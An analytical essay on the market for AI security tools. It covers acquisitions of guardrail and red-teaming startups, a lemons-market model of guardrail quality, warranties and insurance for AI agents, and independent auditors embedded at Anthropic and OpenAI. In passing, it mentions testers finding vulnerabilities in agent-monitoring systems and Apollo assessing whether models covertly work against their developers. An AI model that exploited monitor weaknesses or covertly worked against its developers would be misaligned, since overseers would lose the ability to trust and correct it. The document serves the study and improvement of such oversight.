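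Founders sometimes sell because running a small company is getting harder. Forrester mentions an unstable economy and pressure on customers' security budgets. But Zenity was unlikely to have been short of money. It announced a $125 million funding round on 3 August 2026, according to Intel Capital's *Zenity Raises $125 Million to Secure the Era of 1 Billion AI* (2026), and four months later agreed to sell for $200 million, or about 40%, more than its last valuation.

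F5 will own Zenity for at least half of this financial year and expects it to add $20 million to F5's revenue in that time. On those figures, F5 is paying at least 17 times Zenity's yearly sales. Founders may accept such an offer simply because they doubt they will get a better one.

### Features and products

Jonathan Care, the KuppingerCole analyst, told Zorz in October 2026 that he expects some AI security tools to end up as features of other products rather than products customers buy for their own sake. These include model scanning, the AI bill of materials (a list of the models and other components in an AI system), and most products that audit a company's AI settings. He thinks they belong inside cloud security, data security or software development platforms.

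Care also thinks separate detectors for prompt injection are "on borrowed time". He expects both gateways, which sit between a company's software and the models it uses, and the model providers' own guardrails to replace them.

He expects the surviving tools to be those that decide what an agent may do while it is running, taking account of the person it is acting for. He bases this on the early market for fraud detection, which he helped to define as an analyst at Gartner. Vendors at first sold separate tools for recognising devices, applying rules and analysing behaviour. A proper market formed when buyers realised they had to combine these signals and decide at the moment of the transaction.

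The online shop's agent shows why the two kinds of tool might fare differently. A filter can look for an attack in a customer's message without other information about the shop, so any company that handles the message could add one. Deciding whether the agent may cancel order 123 takes more work, because the software has to establish who is asking, whose order it is and what the agent has permission to do, and combine the answers from several systems before the cancellation goes through. The shop may well pay for that separately if nothing it already owns can do it.

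Anaconda's purchase of Enkrypt AI fits the forecast because it moves security checks into developers' tools. But a product can survive even if its maker doesn't stay independent. Care's examples of consolidation, all from 2026, are Cisco's purchase of Astrix, 1Password's of Apono and Check Point's of Cyata. All three startups worked on the identities and permissions of agents or other software, which is close to the category he expects to last. Zenity, which also checks agents' actions as they happen, has now been bought too. Platforms may most want to own the tools that have the best prospects as products.

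Care could be wrong about prompt injection. A model provider's guardrail suits a company that uses one provider, but a company that switches between models from Anthropic and Google may prefer one set of rules for both, which a gateway could supply. A specialist could still keep its customers if its detector caught many more attacks, and companies with risky agents would have good reason to pay for the better detection.

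### Waiting for the integration

Forrester warns that customers won't find the new tools in their favourite suite immediately. It thinks the acquired startups should be faster to integrate than some other acquisitions, because they have fewer products and connect well to other software.

CrowdStrike plans to release the Fiddler and Dreadnode products in the quarter that ends in January 2027, the same quarter in which it expects to complete the purchases. That leaves little time for changes, so Fiddler's tool, renamed Falcon Observe, will probably be much the same software. Existing users may be glad of that, but they will have to wait longer for the advantages of a joint platform. Engineers who are moving a detector into a new system also have less time to update it against new attacks.

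Sometimes the buyer is itself bought before the work is finished. Varonis bought AllTrue.ai in February 2026. In October, Proofpoint agreed to buy Varonis for $6.3 billion, and it expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 (Coker, 2026, *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*). An AllTrue.ai customer will then have had three suppliers in about 16 months without choosing to switch. Proofpoint is a portfolio company of the private equity firm Thoma Bravo, which may one day want to sell it.

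Proofpoint will also own two similar tools, Acuvity's and AllTrue.ai's. It bought Acuvity in the same month that Varonis bought AllTrue.ai. CrowdStrike will have two red-teaming tools if it completes its purchase of Zscaler, because Zscaler owns SplxAI and CrowdStrike is buying Dreadnode. A company with two similar products has a reason to close one, and a customer may be using the one it closes.

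### Included in the price

A company can end up with a platform's guardrail without really choosing it. It may pick a security vendor for its laptop protection and use the AI filter because the price includes it. The vendor gets paid even if the filter is poor. A startup whose guardrail blocks too many honest users can at least learn of the problem from lost sales, whereas a company annoyed by a bundled filter can switch it off without the vendor losing any revenue.

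Forrester advises customers to ask which functions work now, and whether the vendor will bundle AI security or sell it separately. If it were sold separately, a customer could more easily refuse a bad guardrail. Before signing, the customer could also run the same attacks against the suite's guardrail and a specialist vendor's.

Bundling makes it harder for small rivals to compete. A startup with a better guardrail has to charge for something the buyer thinks it already has. It may also need technical access from the platform vendor. Anand said that Zenity can enforce rules only as far as its integrations reach, and the same is true of other startups. A vendor with its own guardrail has little reason to give a competitor deeper access.

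Platform vendors would eventually suffer too if bundles left new startups without customers. They have relied on startups to invent most of their AI safety tools, so they would have less to buy when the next kind of attack appears. For now, their purchases of startups encourage investment in new ones. Care says that investors favour AI companies because they believe that is where the exits are, and a $700 million sale will not discourage them.

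Richard Stiennon, founder of the research firm IT-Harvest, rejects the idea that security is settling on a few platforms. In an interview with Breen (2026), *Platformisation is a myth*, he says older vendors could be in serious trouble if they fail to adapt to AI. Prompt Security's map gives his view some support, because the number of sellers on it kept growing in the second half of 2026 while acquisitions continued, though better counting may explain some of the growth.

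HiddenLayer, which scans AI models for malicious code and protects them while they are in use, is among the firms that have stayed independent. Care expects platforms to absorb model scanning, among other tools. If companies that already have a scanner in their security suite keep paying for HiddenLayer's, he will have been wrong about at least that category.

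## The case that buyers cannot tell good tools from bad

Sceptics doubt that customers can pick the tools that work, though supporters of both startups and platforms assume they will. If the online shop can't tell whether a guardrail stops attacks, it will choose by price, convenience or brand. Vendors will then compete on those things, whether the market has 466 vendors or two.

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how this kind of ignorance can ruin a market, using the example of used cars, where the seller knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon") and the buyer doesn't. The same argument applies to a hypothetical market in guardrails.

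### How good tools disappear

Half the guardrails in this market are good and half are bad. To keep the sums simple, each seller has one customer.

| | Yearly worth to a buyer | Yearly cost to supply | Gain if it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good guardrail | $100,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| Bad guardrail | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

If buyers could tell good tools from bad, both would sell, the good ones for $70,000 to $100,000 and the bad ones for $10,000 to $20,000.

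Now suppose buyers know that half the guardrails are bad, but not which half. A guardrail picked at random is worth $60,000 on average, so a careful buyer won't pay more than that. Sellers of good guardrails would lose $10,000 a year at that price, so they leave. Buyers realise that only bad guardrails remain, so the price falls to $20,000 at most. Nobody can now buy a good guardrail, even though buyers wanted them and sellers could have supplied them at a profit.

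Adding a hundred startups with the same mix of good and bad guardrails would leave the average worth at $60,000. A higher share of good guardrails would raise it. If that share is q, the average is $20,000 + $80,000 × q, which reaches the good sellers' $70,000 once five in eight are good. The argument therefore holds only if more than three in eight guardrails are bad and buyers can't tell which.

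### What a test can fix

A laboratory now charges sellers $10,000 to test a guardrail. If every good guardrail passes and every bad one fails, buyers know that a certified guardrail is worth $100,000. The test raises the cost of supplying a good guardrail to $80,000, but sellers can still make a profit, so good guardrails return to the market.

If bad guardrails pass the test as easily as good ones, a certified guardrail is worth $60,000 on average, the same as before the test. Sellers of good guardrails now need $80,000 to break even, so they are further from doing so.

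Most real tests let some bad products through. If a bad guardrail passes with probability p and every seller takes the test, the average certified guardrail is worth ($100,000 + $20,000 × p) ÷ (1 + p). That covers the good sellers' $80,000 only if p is one in three or less. When p is below one in eight, bad sellers won't take the test, because a certificate would raise their price by at most $80,000, and a less than one-in-eight chance of that is worth less than the $10,000 fee.

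Second attempts can ruin a test that would otherwise work. If one in four bad sellers passes, a certified guardrail is worth $84,000 on average and good sellers stay. But if bad sellers who fail can try once more at another laboratory, about 44% of them end up with a certificate. The average value falls to about $76,000, and good sellers leave again. In *Cyber warranties*, Woods and Moore describe a computer security certification scheme that gave vendors a reason to shop around for the evaluator who would give them "the easiest ride".

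A certificate can even be a sign that a product is less safe. The Lippard Blog's *The economics of information security* (2007) mentions Ben Edelman's finding that websites certified by TRUSTe, a privacy seal, were more likely to contain malicious content than websites as a whole. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) quotes Anderson and Moore as saying that some evaluation schemes were so badly run that approved products were less secure than random ones. This can happen when dubious sellers have the most to gain from a seal, since a well-known bank, for example, doesn't need one to attract visitors.

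Guardrails also need repeated testing because they go out of date. In the example, three tests a year would use up the good seller's $30,000 gain. A vendor with a thousand customers could spread the fee for each test across them, at $10 per customer. Frequent testing therefore favours large sellers, whatever the quality of their tools.

### Memory sticks and firewalls

*A Security Market for Lemons*, a 2007 essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier, applies Akerlof's idea to computer security. Schneier's main example is Secustick, a USB stick that supposedly erased itself after too many wrong passwords. Its maker said that French intelligence had approved it and that militaries and banks used it. Tweakers.net found that the stick erased nothing, its password was easy to bypass, and it didn't encrypt the data.

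Schneier had just received an encrypted USB stick from another company, Kingston, and admitted that he couldn't tell whether it was any better. A secure stick takes longer to design and test and usually has fewer features, so an insecure one costs less, reaches customers sooner and looks better on a comparison chart.

He thinks the same thing happened to firewalls. More than a hundred competed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and the winners were the ones that were easy to set up and didn't annoy users. He gives no measurements of the firewalls that lost, so this is an experienced observer's impression.

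Schneier's remedies are signals that help buyers recognise quality, such as warranties, independent testers, technical standards and reputation, but he considers most of them mediocre. Complex products are slow and expensive to test, and the vendor has often released a new version by the time the results come out. Magazine reviews tended to cover what was easy to measure, such as a firewall's speed.

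One reader objected that a used-car dealer sells to each customer once, whereas a software company wants customers to buy the next version and would suffer for selling them a lemon. This incentive works only when customers discover the fault. Another reader asked Schneier why he trusted his own encryption software, and he replied that he personally knew the company's technology chief and some of its programmers. Trust based on personal acquaintance is not much help to an online shop choosing a tool.

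### When sellers don't know either

Ian Grigg, who works on the security of financial systems, rejects this diagnosis in *The Market for Silver Bullets* (2008). He points out that a buyer's ignorance doesn't prove that the seller knows any better.

Any company could calculate what a safety tool is worth if it knew how much the tool reduces the cost and probability of an attack, but nobody knows either figure. Suppose an attack costs C and has a probability p of happening. A tool that reduces the cost by a fraction S and the probability by a fraction s is worth C × p × (S + s − S × s). For example, if an attack would cost a company $1 million and has a 10% chance of happening this year, the expected loss is $100,000. A guardrail that halved the chance and reduced the cost by a fifth would be worth $60,000.

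Grigg compares security products to a burglar alarm. The owner can check that it beeps, but not that it prevents burglaries. Hiring a burglar to test it would tell the owner little, because the burglar might be incompetent or dishonest, and the next one will look for a different gap. The alarm company can't be sure the alarm works either, because attackers study it and change their methods, which makes its past results a poor guide to future ones.

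He sorts markets by who has enough information to make a sensible decision:

| | Buyer is well informed | Buyer isn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller is well informed** | Ordinary goods | Lemons, such as used cars |
| **Seller isn't** | "Limes", such as insurance | Silver bullets, such as security |

Buyers of silver bullets still have to choose something, and Grigg thinks they mainly try to avoid blame. Suppose three banks each use a different security product. When one is robbed, the other two reassure their customers that they use something else, and the damage to its reputation may do the victim more harm than the theft. Each bank can protect itself by buying whatever the others have, until all three own the same products and call them "best practices". Chance largely determines which products these are. After that, a bank that replaces one with something better will look reckless if anything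 goes wrong.

Attackers can then work around the list. American banking regulators began to insist on two-factor login in late 2004. Grigg says that within a year, before the banks had made the change, attackers were using malicious software inside the customer's browser to get past it.

Venture in Security's *Cybersecurity is not a market for lemons*, written with the head of security engineering at the software company Notion, gives a more recent version of Grigg's argument. It says buyers look at a startup's investors, its founders' military or intelligence backgrounds, the customer logos on its website, analysts' reports and colleagues' opinions. It adds that in 2024 a buyer needed a special reason not to choose CrowdStrike for protecting computers. This reliance on reputation also helps platform vendors sell AI guardrails, even if nobody has compared their detectors with a specialist's.

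When Grigg published a draft for comment on his blog (iang, 2006), a reader objected that copying need not produce a single herd. Banks and software startups could easily settle on different lists, which would leave more room for new products than Grigg allows. Grigg himself calls his claims hypotheses and says that no product belongs entirely in one box of the table.

### Different cures

If sellers know which tools are good, warranties and tests can get them to reveal it, because both cost less for a seller of good tools than for a seller of bad ones. If sellers don't know either, they have nothing to reveal, and Grigg expects that certification would then add costs and fix everybody's attention on an outdated list.

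Grigg would rather produce new information. Companies could share details of attacks or pay outsiders to find weaknesses. Governments could make companies report breaches, as a California law did for stolen personal data. After the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed a large breach in early 2005, several other organisations soon admitted theirs. Grigg takes this as a sign that such breaches had already been common.

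He also wants buyers to consider how often a product gets tested in real use. Barings, a British bank, seemed secure until a single failure destroyed it. Visa suffers millions of small frauds a year, so it has good evidence about which defences work. By that reasoning, buyers can judge a guardrail's false positives far better than how well it stops rare attacks.

AI safety tools seem to have both problems. A vendor sees attacks on all its customers and has test results it didn't publish, so it knows more than the buyer about known attacks, but it doesn't know what attackers will try next month. It may not even know how well its own product is working. Shire and Kim found that a model update can disrupt a guardrail while barely changing the usual quality score, so a vendor could sell that guardrail in good faith.

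Akerlof's buyers know they can't judge quality and refuse to pay much, whereas spending on AI security is rising quickly. This could mean that buyers of AI security can judge quality, but they may also overestimate it or pay mainly to avoid blame. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) discusses a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. Grigg acknowledged that this result fits both theories, since it shows only that buyers don't know how effective their controls are.

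He suggests a better test, which is to ask vendors what they would most like to take from their competitors. Someone could already ask guardrail vendors this. If vendors want records of attacks, some sellers know something valuable about security. If they want customer lists, that supports his view.

### What security chiefs said

The largest body of testimony on this comes from Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020). Joseph Hubback, an independent consultant, interviewed more than 100 people between April and September that year. About half were chief information security officers, many at very large companies. The rest included vendors, company leaders, testers and officials. Hubback chose them for their expertise and to balance roles. Most of the confidential interviews lasted about an hour.

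Ninety percent of the interviewees said that security technology doesn't work as well as it should. One security chief said "we buy it, and then we cross our fingers". When interviewees were asked how they judged a product's effectiveness, none referred to a common definition, and almost all needed a couple of minutes to think.

Few buyers seem to test tools thoroughly. One technology chief estimated that 80% of organisations buy a tool to satisfy a compliance requirement without really checking that it works, 19% look more closely, and 1% test it fully. Some other interviewees broadly agreed, but these figures are guesses. Only about a fifth of the security chiefs brought up penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in. More than half said they relied on advice from colleagues at other companies, but if the estimate is roughly right, most of those colleagues haven't tested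 the product either.

Proper testing is also expensive. A telecommunications company told Hubback that each detailed set of tests cost it hundreds of thousands of dollars, more than a good guardrail in the example is worth in a year. Thirty buyers sharing a $300,000 test would pay $10,000 each, but somebody would have to organise them. About two-thirds of the interviewees proposed independent, published assessments, which would spread the cost among buyers.

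The study is good evidence of what experienced buyers thought, but weak evidence of how well products worked. Hubback didn't measure any products or draw a random sample. He kept editorial control, but his time was paid for by Garrison Technology, a security vendor that could benefit if customers demanded tougher tests. After his open questions, he presented the lemons explanation himself. Everyone who saw a problem with the technology agreed with it, but people often accept a plausible explanation from an interviewer. He doesn't seem to have offered them Grigg's explanation, although several described buying well-known brands and doing what other buyers did. The interviews also took place before companies were buying guardrails for AI agents.

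### Warranties

A warranty could show quality more reliably than a certificate, because it costs a bad seller more than a good one. Suppose a good guardrail lets through a serious attack once every 20 years, and a bad guardrail lets one through every two years. A promise to pay $200,000 each time would cost the good seller an average of $10,000 a year and the bad seller $100,000. The bad seller's total costs would then be $110,000, which is more than a guardrail sells for even when buyers believe it is good. The good seller would need only $80,000 to cover its costs.

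A small warranty doesn't have this effect, because a bad seller can afford to offer it and pass for a good one. If the warranty paid $10,000, it would cost the bad seller only $5,000 a year.

Woods and Moore examined 15 warranties on security products. Ten covered only the repair or replacement of a faulty product. The other five covered some of the costs of an attack, with limits between $10,000 and $5 million. None covered regulatory fines or claims by other people, such as customers whose data the attackers stole.

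The exclusions removed much of the remaining coverage. A backup service wouldn't pay for breaches caused by weak or stolen passwords. A monitoring company covered only attacks by the most sophisticated intruders, which is odd, since simpler attacks should be easier to detect. A firm that reviewed source code excluded previously unknown vulnerabilities. That last exclusion fits Grigg's theory well, because a seller can't sensibly insure against attacks that nobody has thought of.

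Woods and Moore conclude that the warranties transferred too little risk to fix the market. They still see some value in the exclusions, because a vendor that lists what it won't pay for has to admit what its product doesn't do. They didn't examine prices, so they couldn't tell whether sellers of poor products charged more to cover the payouts.

A vendor's warranty is a weaker sign of quality when the insurer backing it can't judge the product. The insurer will charge good and bad vendors similar premiums, so both will offer the warranty. Hubback found that some insurers had relied on vendors' marketing material, and he wrote that insurer-backed warranties are too easy to get.

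Without an insurer, a startup may be unable to pay customers what it promised. One new attack could defeat the same guardrail at many customers at once. If 500 of them claimed $200,000 each, the vendor would owe $100 million, more than most young companies have raised.

### Insurance and certificates for AI agents

Several companies now offer financial coverage for AI agents. Most of their policies cover harm an agent causes and don't guarantee that a guardrail will work, but an insurer that inspects agents has a reason to find out which protections work.

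Larger insurers are mostly withdrawing from AI coverage. American state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS. Insurers have filed exclusions for generative AI in 49 states, according to Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (2026), though they don't necessarily apply every exclusion they file.

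Insurers are cautious partly because they lack information. Lloyd's insurers admitted in a 2025 survey that most of their answers about AI were based on opinion because they had little data. An insurer often doesn't know how the shop uses its agent, let alone whether the guardrail works.

The usual security questions don't help much. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to give insurers better evidence about AI risk, told Hinton that she had examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and that standard precautions, such as software updates and stronger logins, would have made no difference in 329 of them. She was judging ordinary cybersecurity controls, so her count doesn't show how many incidents an AI guardrail would have prevented.

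The specialists take different approaches:

| Company | What it offers | What a buyer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Pays if an AI system's accuracy falls below an agreed level | A good deal, if the agreed measure matters to the buyer |
| Armilla | Covers errors and poor performance, up to $25 million | Depends on how closely it inspects the system |
| AIUC | Certifies agents and arranges cover of up to $50 million | Depends on how many bad agents fail its tests |
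| Klaimee | Evaluates, certifies and insures an agent | Depends on whether riskier agents pay more |
| Mount | Attacks an agent's workflow, helps fix it, then insures it | Promising, if Mount bears losses it failed to prevent |
| Harbor | Monitors agents, blocks bad actions and covers remaining risk | Promising, if it can afford the claims |

Munich Re's policy is the easiest to interpret, because errors in ordinary use happen often enough to be counted. The insurer evaluated one mortgage-screening AI system itself before covering it. Accuracy under attack is much harder to agree on in advance.

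ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories to earn AIUC's certificate. The certificate made insurance available for problems such as an agent giving a customer wrong information. A buyer would learn more from the share of applicants that fail than from the number of tests. If almost every agent passes eventually, the certificate is like the easy test in the example.

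The vendor also has some control over what AIUC examines. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that the standard doesn't define an "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and what its tools and data include. The vendor also chooses the auditor, although AIUC does the technical testing itself. The shop should check that the certificate covers the agent and model version it is buying.

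Zeltser compares AIUC's mix of roles to that of the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. Co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". The strength of that incentive depends on who pays the claims. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, a partner insurer pays AIUC commission on policies, part of which depends on results. If so, a year of high claims would reduce AIUC's income, but the partner would pay the claims. Mindgard sells AI security testing and may gain from doubts about AIUC.

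The newest companies promise speed or combine protection with insurance. Klaimee advertises evaluation, certification, insurance and the documents that corporate customers want "all in under 24 hours". It raised $5.5 million in seed funding, according to FinTech Global's *Klaimee lands $5.5m to insure autonomous AI agents*. Automated tests can be fast and strict, so the speed alone doesn't show that the tests are weak, but a buyer should ask how many agents Klaimee refuses.

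Mount, a startup in the Y Combinator accelerator programme, looks for weaknesses in a company's agents before insuring the remaining risk. Harbor goes further and blocks bad actions while the agents run, so it would pay for some of its own tool's failures, which is close to the warranty in the example. Harbor has just raised $10 million, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Unless a larger insurer backs it, 50 claims of $200,000 each would use up that money.

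Earlier insurers weren't strict, even though they had money at stake. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. CSIS blames this on insurers having no way to check customers' security, and wants licensed organisations to verify companies' claims and a national database of AI incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff also want regulators to collect standard incident data, a remedy close to Grigg's.

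An insurer's prices could eventually help the shop judge which guardrails work better. If the insurer charged customers using one guardrail less than similar customers using another, and based the difference on claims it had received, the shop would have evidence that no salesperson could provide. The insurer would need many claims and a record of which guardrail each customer was using. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and most guardrails on sale today will have changed greatly long before that much time passes.

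## The case for assessors independent of AI developers

A buyer who can't judge an AI system, or the tools that protect it, could rely on an outside assessor. But a favorable report is weak evidence if an unfavorable one would have hurt the assessor's own interests. A developer that tests its own model usually wants to release it, and a vendor that tests its own guardrail wants to sell it. Advocates of independent assessment therefore want assessors who neither build AI systems nor sell protection for them.

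Selling protection can distort a test in either direction. If a vendor offers the online shop a free red-teaming exercise, it gains by finding as many weaknesses as it can before the shop buys its guardrail, and few afterwards. Large security companies increasingly own both attack tools and guardrails. CrowdStrike, for example, is buying Dreadnode's attack tools and Fiddler's guardrails at the same time, so it will be able to test its own guardrails.

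### What an independent audit involves

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a detailed proposal for auditing AI developers. They define auditing as a third party rigorously verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep, secure access to non-public information. They define "frontier" AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

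Most outside testers have had much less access than that, typically to the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests couldn't have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. A company's internal audit department has the access that outside testers lack, but it answers to the company.

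Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, the auditor sees more private information and relies less on the company's own statements. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level, so even a very good audit today depends on a fair amount of honesty from the company.

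The proposal covers only companies that build frontier models, so it leaves out the online shop and its guardrail vendor. It still matters to the shop, because an assessment of the shop's agent can't be fully credible if nobody has audited the model the agent runs on.

Companies, non-profits, accounting firms, law firms and government bodies could all do this work. A large pool of auditors is more likely to contain the rare skills an audit needs, and auditors who use different methods are less likely to all miss the same fault. Competition should also encourage them to find cheaper and more secure ways of working. The paper also opposes depending entirely on governments for expertise and speed. Several of the people who wrote it work for organisations that could win some of this business, including METR, Apollo, Transluce and AIUC.

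### Shares, fees and the choice of auditor

Under the proposed rule, a lead auditor may not directly own shares in the company under audit, but other members of the team may if they disclose them. Many experts on frontier AI own such shares, and excluding them all might leave too few auditors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

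An auditor's pay must not depend on its verdict, and no single client should supply too much of its income. Other professions often set that limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. An auditor that works only for frontier developers would struggle to stay under it. If its only clients were four developers paying $1 million a year each, each would supply 25% of its income, and it would need another $6 million from other customers to bring each share down to 10%. Brundage and colleagues think frontier AI may need a higher limit. The auditor could also take on ordinary companies as clients, though Hobbhahn warned that such work can draw an evaluator away from frontier models.

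An auditor paid a fixed fee still has to worry about next year's contract. If a harsh report lowers the chance of renewing a $1 million contract from 90% to 50%, it costs the auditor $400,000 in expected revenue, even if the client never complains.

The client also chooses the auditor, which Brundage and colleagues say has caused recurring problems in other industries. They want standard contracts, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and public disclosure of financial ties. They also want auditors to keep assurance separate from consulting. That rule could affect Accenture, a consulting firm that is one of Anthropic's evaluators, if it also advises Anthropic. They call for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors that don't go through the client.

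### Access as a form of payment

There are many warnings that such pressures could change what assessors write, but much less evidence that they do. Some of the best evidence comes from METR, which takes no money from AI companies.

METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies it assesses, and that this affected the project. It offered participants a "silent exit", objected to relatively few redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

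An assessor that didn't need future access to the companies would probably have argued more about redactions, though METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is often just good practice. METR had no fee to protect, but it needed the companies to grant it access again, so non-profit status solves only part of the problem.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges makes a good case that METR would fail the independence test applied to accountants, but doesn't show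 that friendships changed any of METR's findings.

Outside testers have found faults in AI developers' systems. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported finding new vulnerabilities at OpenAI in a similar exercise, conducted with an employee of Redwood Research. Brundage and colleagues add that British and American government testers identified problems that developers fixed before release.

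These results show that outside testing is useful, but they don't show how much independence adds. A developer could measure this by letting two teams examine the same model. The developer would choose and pay one team, and a third party would pick the other by lot and pay it from a common fund. If both teams reported the same faults, the conflicts of interest would matter less than critics think.

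### What redaction removes

METR's latest work at Anthropic shows how much evidence a company can remove from a report without changing its conclusions. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

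Anthropic could redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose when important findings rested on redacted material.

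Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as shareholders have to trust a financial auditor because they can't read the company's invoices. Any doubt about the assessor's independence is more serious when readers can't check its reasoning.

Even so, the public learned something it wouldn't have learned from Anthropic alone. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement wasn't false, but readers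 could easily have taken it to mean a speedup well below two.

### The agreements of late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October, and OpenAI named its four assessors a month later.

| Assessor and host | What it examines | Access | Limits on publication |
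|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, test runs and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, data and monitoring systems | Redactions, and restrictions on using what employees say |
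| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's alignment tests are | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected tests | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Goodfire's researchers, using its own software | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but publishes some findings |

Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that the company can't veto METR's reports. However, it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

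OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee level" access, but the pilot looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves individual Transluce staff members and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

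*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rules on what Apollo may publish, some of which are unusual. If an OpenAI engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week, for example, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, perhaps from logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

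Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because several of the worst risks arise during internal use. However, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, and Transluce can take disagreements directly to the committee.

METR accepts no payment from Anthropic for its work there, and Transluce accepts none from OpenAI. But Anthropic gave METR free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models, and OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing, equipment and workspace. Although these benefits are small, neither assessor could easily do the work without them.

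GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's pilots with Transluce and Apollo will end within months, though Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz approves of OpenAI's choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced it to admit any, but he thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that good findings achieve little if they don't influence what a company decides to train or release.

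### When the developer buys the tester

Promptfoo, founded in 2024, makes a tool that developers use to test and attack their own AI applications. It works with models from many companies. By early 2026 Promptfoo had only 23 employees, but more than 350,000 developers had used its tool, and 130,000 of them were active each month. Its users included teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500.

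On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for creating and running AI agents at work. OpenAI promised to continue building the open-source version. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, also promised to keep serving existing customers and supporting a diverse range of providers and models. They expected access to OpenAI's research to improve the product.

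The purchase creates a conflict of interest when customers use Promptfoo to compare suppliers. If the online shop tests an OpenAI model against one from Anthropic, it is now using a tool that OpenAI owns. OpenAI could add support for its competitors' new models late, or give low priority to testing for an attack that its own models handle badly. This could happen without any intent to rig the comparison, because engineers naturally spend most of their time on the products their employer sells.

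The open-source code limits the damage, because the shop can read the tests, add its own, or keep using an old version. Promptfoo's users also ran the tests themselves and saw the results, so they didn't have to take its word as they would an auditor's. The parts that OpenAI builds into Frontier will probably be harder for outsiders to inspect.

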